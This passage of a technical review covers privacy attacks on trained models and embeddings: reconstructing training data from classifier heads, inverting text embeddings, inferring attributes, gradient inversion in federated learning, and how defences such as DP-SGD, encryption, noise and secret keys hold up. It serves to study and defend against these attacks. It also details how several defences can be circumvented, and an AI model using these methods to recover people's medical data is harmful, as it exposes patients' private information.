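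Each candidate in the KKT attack has a label, so a match would show the attacker both that the letter was in the training set and whether the clinic had marked it as urgent. If the head predicted a disease, the label would be the patient's diagnosis. Near-identical letters would be hard to tell apart, and a blend of two embeddings could match the wrong patient.

*ImpMIA*, which checks known examples against a model's weights, comes closest to testing this idea. It doesn't have to search for words, so it should also work on letters, but all its published tests used image classifiers.

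A vector can also reveal facts about someone the attacker has never heard of. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* cites Song and Raghunathan, who showed that text embeddings expose sensitive attributes of the text. The attacker collects public texts with a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, trains a classifier on their embeddings, and applies it to the recovered vector.

The experiments with clinical trials suggest that a very simple classifier might be enough to predict an attribute from an embedding. Ondov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the age and sex of a trial's participants from the embedding of its abstract. Each classifier uses a single weighted sum of the coordinates, which gives a direction in the embedding space that corresponds to the attribute. When the researchers moved an embedding along one of these directions, the decoded abstract changed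 to match.

Such a sum can survive large errors in the vector. Let x be a letter's true embedding, centred and scaled to length 1, and suppose the attack recovers

x̂ = 0.75x + 0.66e,

where e is an error of length 1 in a random direction perpendicular to x. The similarity to the true embedding is then 0.75. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only about 0.036 along any particular line, so the error shifts the classifier's sum by about 0.024. If the true embedding has a component of 0.1 along the direction for sex, the recovered vector has about 0.075, give or take 0.024. Its sign, which decides the answer, would be right more than 99% of the time.

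Errors in real attacks aren't random in this way. If the search merges the letters of a man and a woman, their components partly cancel and the answer may be wrong. Oz and colleagues didn't test how well their recovered vectors reveal attributes, although they could do so without inverting any of them.

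## Defences and what they cost

The easiest defences change how the clinic trains its head, reversing the conditions under which the KKT attack works best. Oz and colleagues' experiments on embeddings cover four: a linear probe, a narrower hidden layer, more training photographs and no weight decay. A fifth, secretly shifting the data, comes from *No Prior, No Leakage*, which tested it only on small images.

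Each change has a drawback. A clinic with 100 photographs may have no way to get 500. A smaller head may classify less accurately, and training without weight decay also loses some accuracy. The changes also don't prevent other attacks. A linear probe still leaks training data through its gradients or through comparison with a second version trained without one patient, and the membership test *ImpMIA* works about as well without weight decay.

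The secret shift is the least convincing of the five. The clinic would add the same secret vector u to every embedding before training, so that an attacker wouldn't know where to search. But the head has to add u to every new photograph too, so anyone who holds the complete head also holds u. Hiding u in a sealed part of the device might not help either. If the hidden layer has biases, the KKT equations for the shifted embeddings give, for every neuron j,

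wⱼ = (a weighted sum of the original embeddings) + bⱼu.

The same u appears in all 500 equations, and the attacker can read every wⱼ and bⱼ. They could estimate u by fitting the weights to the biases, and a larger shift would be easier to estimate.

### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set S of possible models,

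P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, one patient's photograph can make any outcome at most about 10% more likely.

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each photograph separately.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C. With C = 4, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2).
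3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the number of photographs and update the weights.

Clipping limits how much one person can change the sum, and the noise hides a change of that size. The amount of noise added in step 3 doesn't depend on the number of photographs, so it matters much less in a large training set. After the division in step 4, the noise is 100 times larger for 10 photographs than for 1,000.

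Maciazek and Allison measured how much this reduces accuracy on very small training sets. They applied DP-SGD to heads trained on frozen backbones, then attacked the heads with their reconstructor, which learns from millions of imitation heads. They chose the training settings to preserve as much accuracy as possible, and counted the attack as stopped when its true-positive rate fell to 1.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that level, the reconstructions had lost most details of the original images.

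| Images | Training set | Largest ε that stopped the attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 7.2 | Over 30 points |
| MNIST | 40 | 6.0 | Just over 10 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15.5 | Over 30 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 41.8 | Just over 10 points |

The formal guarantee is weak at these settings. At ε = 7.2, one person's data could make an outcome about 1,300 times more likely, and at ε = 41.8 the factor is about 10¹⁸. The evidence of protection therefore comes from testing one attack, and a stronger attack might succeed against the same amount of noise. The trade-off also differs between the two dataset sizes. With 40 images, the undefended attack had a true-positive rate of only about 5%, so the clinic would give up ten points of accuracy to remove a fairly small risk.

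According to earlier work by Maciazek and Allison, differential privacy can stop even an attacker who knows every training example but one, with little or no loss of accuracy, if the training set is large enough. They also argue that small amounts of noise would disrupt the KKT attack, since it depends on a head that has nearly converged. "Reconstructing Training Data in Embedding Space" reports a large loss of accuracy, but this is compatible with their findings because the loss comes from having so few images.

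A theorem by Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, supports the argument about the KKT attack. For losses with a single well-defined minimum, such as that of a linear probe with weight decay, they show that DP-SGD can leave the expected loss above the minimum by up to

ηla²σ² / (2c),

where η is the learning rate, a the clipping limit, σ the noise level, and l and c bound the curvature of the loss from above and below. More training doesn't reduce this bound. The noise keeps pushing the weights away from the point where the attacker's equation holds, which also explains why it costs accuracy. A direct test would train heads like those of Oz and colleagues with increasing noise and count the embeddings recovered from each.

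DP-SGD also protects only information that passes through the noisy gradients. If the clinic standardises its embeddings, the head contains their exact average, and that average alone can reveal a deleted patient's embedding. To prevent this, the clinic would have to compute the average and standard deviation from public photographs or add noise to them separately.

With that fixed, the guarantee also covers attacks that compare two versions of a head. The version trained after a patient's deletion contains nothing about her, so she is as well protected as if the clinic had released only the first version. The other patients' data is used to train both versions, so the total ε for each of them is the sum of the two versions' values.

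### Encrypting the head

*Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption*, a later version of the same paper on small training sets, proposes hiding the weights instead of adding noise to them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. It normally protects the input, so a server can classify a photograph without decrypting it. The reverse scheme leaves the photograph readable and encrypts the weights of the head.

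This is cheaper than encrypting a whole network. The frozen backbone runs normally, and a linear probe then needs only

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b,

where the device knows every coordinate xₖ but has only encrypted versions of the weights. It multiplies encrypted numbers by known ones and adds up the results. Encryption leaves the classifier's accuracy intact, and without the key an attacker has neither weights nor scores to work with.

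The main drawback is inconvenience, because the device can't decrypt the score it computes and has to send it to someone the clinic trusts with the key. Whoever decrypts the score also has to be careful about what they return. With exact scores, an attacker could recover a two-class probe by submitting 769 suitably different photographs and solving for its 768 weights and one bias. Returning only the predicted class and limiting the number of queries would make this much harder.

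### Changing the gradients

In joint training, each clinic can alter its gradient before sending it. In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the common ways to do this and explain why attackers can often work around them.

Clipping shortens the gradient, but the server can estimate the clipping limit from the lengths of the gradients it receives. It doesn't need that estimate to attack a fully connected layer in the head, because dividing the layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the embedding, and clipping scales both by the same factor. For example, a weight gradient of (−0.6, 0, −0.3) and a bias gradient of −0.3 give the embedding (2, 0, 1), and they still do if clipping halves both.

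Gradient compression either stores each value with fewer bits or sends only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the second case, the server can see which values are missing and ignore them when it compares trial gradients with the real one. Zhang and colleagues also point out a simpler attack. If the server suspects that a photograph comes from a collection it already has, it can compute the gradient for every image in the collection and look for a match.

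Gong and colleagues tested several defences against *ARES*, their attack in which a server alters the model. The table compares reconstruction quality with and without three of these defences.

| Defence | Images per round | PSNR without it | PSNR with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, ε = 10 | 32 from ImageNet | 104.9 dB | About 20 dB |
| Transforming the images before training | 32 from CIFAR-10 | 92.3 dB | 86.8 dB |
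| Secure aggregation, 10 clients | 320 in total | Not given | 53.7 dB |
| Secure aggregation, 10 clients | 640 in total | Not given | 51.9 dB |

Only noise made a visible difference, and more noise than this sharply reduced training accuracy. The ε here describes noise on shared gradients, so it isn't comparable with the values for DP-SGD above. The score for transformed images measures how well the attack recovered the transformed versions, but a rotated or recoloured lesion may still identify a patient. Compression reduced reconstruction quality, but Gong and colleagues mainly compare the result with that of an older attack, whose PSNR was a fifth as high when clients stored gradients with fewer bits and a third as high when they sent only the largest values. That comparison ranks the attacks but doesn't show how much protection compression gives.

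Newer defences choose the direction of the noise. Zhang and colleagues have each client try several random updates perpendicular to its true gradient and send one that reduces the loss enough. The server then never receives the gradient itself. Ren and Zhang object that a perpendicular step can't reduce a convex loss. Such a loss always satisfies

L(w′) ≥ L(w) + ∇L(w) · (w′ − w),

and the last term is zero if the step is perpendicular to the gradient. The objection applies to a linear probe, whose loss is convex, but a head with a hidden layer may still improve. Ren and Zhang also found an error in an earlier defence based on perpendicular gradients. Its updates actually pointed partly along the true gradient, and training could fail once they corrected this.

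Ren and Zhang's method, NODE, keeps the true gradient and adds noise perpendicular to it. The noise shrinks in proportion to the gradient, so the cosine similarity between the sent and true gradients stays fixed. Unlike DP-SGD, NODE therefore leaves no permanent gap in the loss. They report that it balances accuracy and protection better than existing defences on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays.

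The clinics' head might still leak under NODE. The attacks in those tests search for inputs whose gradients match the noisy gradient the server receives, and the safety bound covers only inputs whose gradients match it exactly. A server could remove some of the noise first. For a single photograph, the gradients of all 500 hidden neurons are multiples of the same embedding, while random noise differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose the noise is ten times as long as the gradient and spreads evenly over the hidden layer's 384,000 incoming weights. The noisy gradient would have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the true one, but the vector whose multiples best fit the 500 neurons' noisy gradients would have a similarity of about 0.9 with the embedding. Larger batches would make this harder.

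### Hiding the gradients

Clients can also encrypt part of what they send, which takes less computation than encrypting everything. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound on reconstruction error for networks with one hidden layer. If a share p of the gradient is hidden and the rest contains noise of size σ, the error is at least of the order of

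σd / ((1 − p)m),

where d is the number of inputs and m the number of hidden units. Hiding 90% of the gradient raises this bound tenfold, but without noise the bound is zero. *HADES* (2026) encrypts selected features instead. With no encryption, a gradient-matching attack reconstructed the images perfectly. With 256 encrypted features, the reconstructions of digits and house numbers were nearly as bad as when the clients encrypted almost everything.

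Secure aggregation hides each client's contribution from the server but reveals the total. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. If two clinics have gradients of 5 and 3 and agree on 100, they send 105 and −97. Neither number reveals much by itself, but they add up to 8, the correct total. This doesn't reduce training accuracy, and an honest-but-curious server now has to separate the photographs of all the clinics at once.

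A malicious server can get around this by sending each client a different model. In tests by Gong and colleagues, each of the ten clients received a convolutional network in which only a few filters worked, and no two clients had the same working filters. The clients' gradients therefore occupied different positions, so adding them together didn't mix them. The clinics in the running example are less exposed to this attack because they have their own copies of the backbone and receive only the head from the server. They could also compare checksums of the head before each round and refuse to train if the checksums differed.

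### Adding noise to stored vectors

A clinic that stores embeddings of its referral letters can add a small random number to every coordinate. The usual choice is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which severely disrupts vec2text but hardly affects tasks such as search.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* why vec2text does so badly. If the embedding service adds noise to every embedding, the target and the guess's embedding are both noisy, and so is the difference between them, which vec2text uses to correct the guess. In a 768-number embedding, the noise has a length of about 0.28, and the noise in the difference has a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, until the corrector is mostly responding to noise.

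Their attack trains another network, h, to remove the noise from both vectors first. The difficulty is that the attacker never sees a noise-free embedding to learn from. A network that simply learned to reproduce its noisy input y would learn nothing useful, so the attack minimises

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

instead, where d is the number of coordinates and div h(y) measures how strongly the output follows changes in the input. On average, this equals the squared distance between h(y) and the unknown clean embedding. If h just copies y, the first term is zero and div h(y) is d, which leaves dσ², the average squared error of the noisy vector itself. The attacker also needs the noise level σ, and can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

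The table gives the results for texts of up to 32 tokens. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text without any noise | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| vec2text, trained on clean vectors | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| vec2text, trained on noisy vectors | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.32 |

On GTR-base, the attack reached 78% of the score possible without noise. It also worked on medical exam questions, which weren't in its training data, raising the score from 0.17 to 0.49. Doubling the noise to 0.02 lowered the GTR-base score only to 0.40, even though Wang and colleagues had trained the attack with noise of 0.01.

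The denoising itself removed less than a third of the squared error on GTR-base and raised the average cosine similarity to the clean embedding only from 0.918 to 0.932. The rest of the improvement came from training the text decoder on denoised vectors. A defence that looks strong against a decoder trained on clean vectors may therefore have little effect on one trained to handle the noise.

### Pooling, learned features and secret keys

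*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) combines noise with pooling. A user's device computes one vector per token, averages every four neighbouring vectors and adds noise. It sends the result, never the text, to a server running a language model trained to process such vectors.

The table shows what the noise cost a model with 8 billion parameters. Both columns include pooling.

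| Questions | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, Pri-DDX | 92.8% | 59.2% |
| Medical, Pri-NLICE | 90.5% | 69.8% |
| Legal, Pri-SLJA | 94.7% | 90.5% |

In one example, an inversion attack reconstructed a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis as a 28-year-old woman with asthma, and then repeated itself. The noise probably accounts for much of this protection. Pooling four vectors discards less than an ordinary text embedding, which reduces a whole letter to one vector. Even from ordinary embeddings, vec2text can recover most short texts exactly. The attack by Wang and colleagues appeared four months later, and a version adapted to pooled vectors would be a harder test.

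Another approach is to train features that are hard to invert. *TrustCLIP* does this for images, and two kinds of decoder that it hadn't used in training also failed to reconstruct the images. It correctly argues that no decoder can recover more about an image than the features contain, but two failed decoders don't show how much the features contain. *Decoy* (2026) points out that learned encodings of this kind don't guarantee a minimum reconstruction error if the recipient knows what sort of data to expect. Existing guarantees require noise in the encoding or the training.

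A secret transformation, such as rotating every embedding in the same way, keeps the accuracy but protects the data only while it stays secret. *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) cites a test in which the attacker had full access to the model and adapted to the defence. The attack always succeeded when the transformation used no key, and never succeeded when it used a key and the attacker had the wrong one. The paper confirmed the keyless result on a model with 27 billion parameters, using a single matrix calculation and no training. A key must also stay secret from anyone who holds matching pairs of inputs and outputs, and 768 independent pairs are enough to work out the key for a plain rotation.

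### Why embeddings are not anonymous

Under European data-protection law, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A clinic therefore does not make its data anonymous just by sharing embeddings, which are lists of numbers, instead of photographs or letters. Maciazek and Allison note that the European Union's AI Act and a British code of practice on AI security already name membership inference and model inversion.

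A public backbone always gives the same photograph the same embedding, so the embedding can serve as an identifier. Two hospitals that share embeddings of the same scan reveal that they have a patient in common. An attacker can also search shared embeddings for a known letter or use them to predict a patient's attributes, just as with vectors recovered from a head.

Noise that makes text hard to decode may barely hinder a search for a known letter. Suppose the letters' embeddings have length 1, and the most similar other letter has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the patient's. Without noise, her letter scores 0.1 higher than that one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate typically changes this gap by only about 0.0045, so the search would still find her letter.
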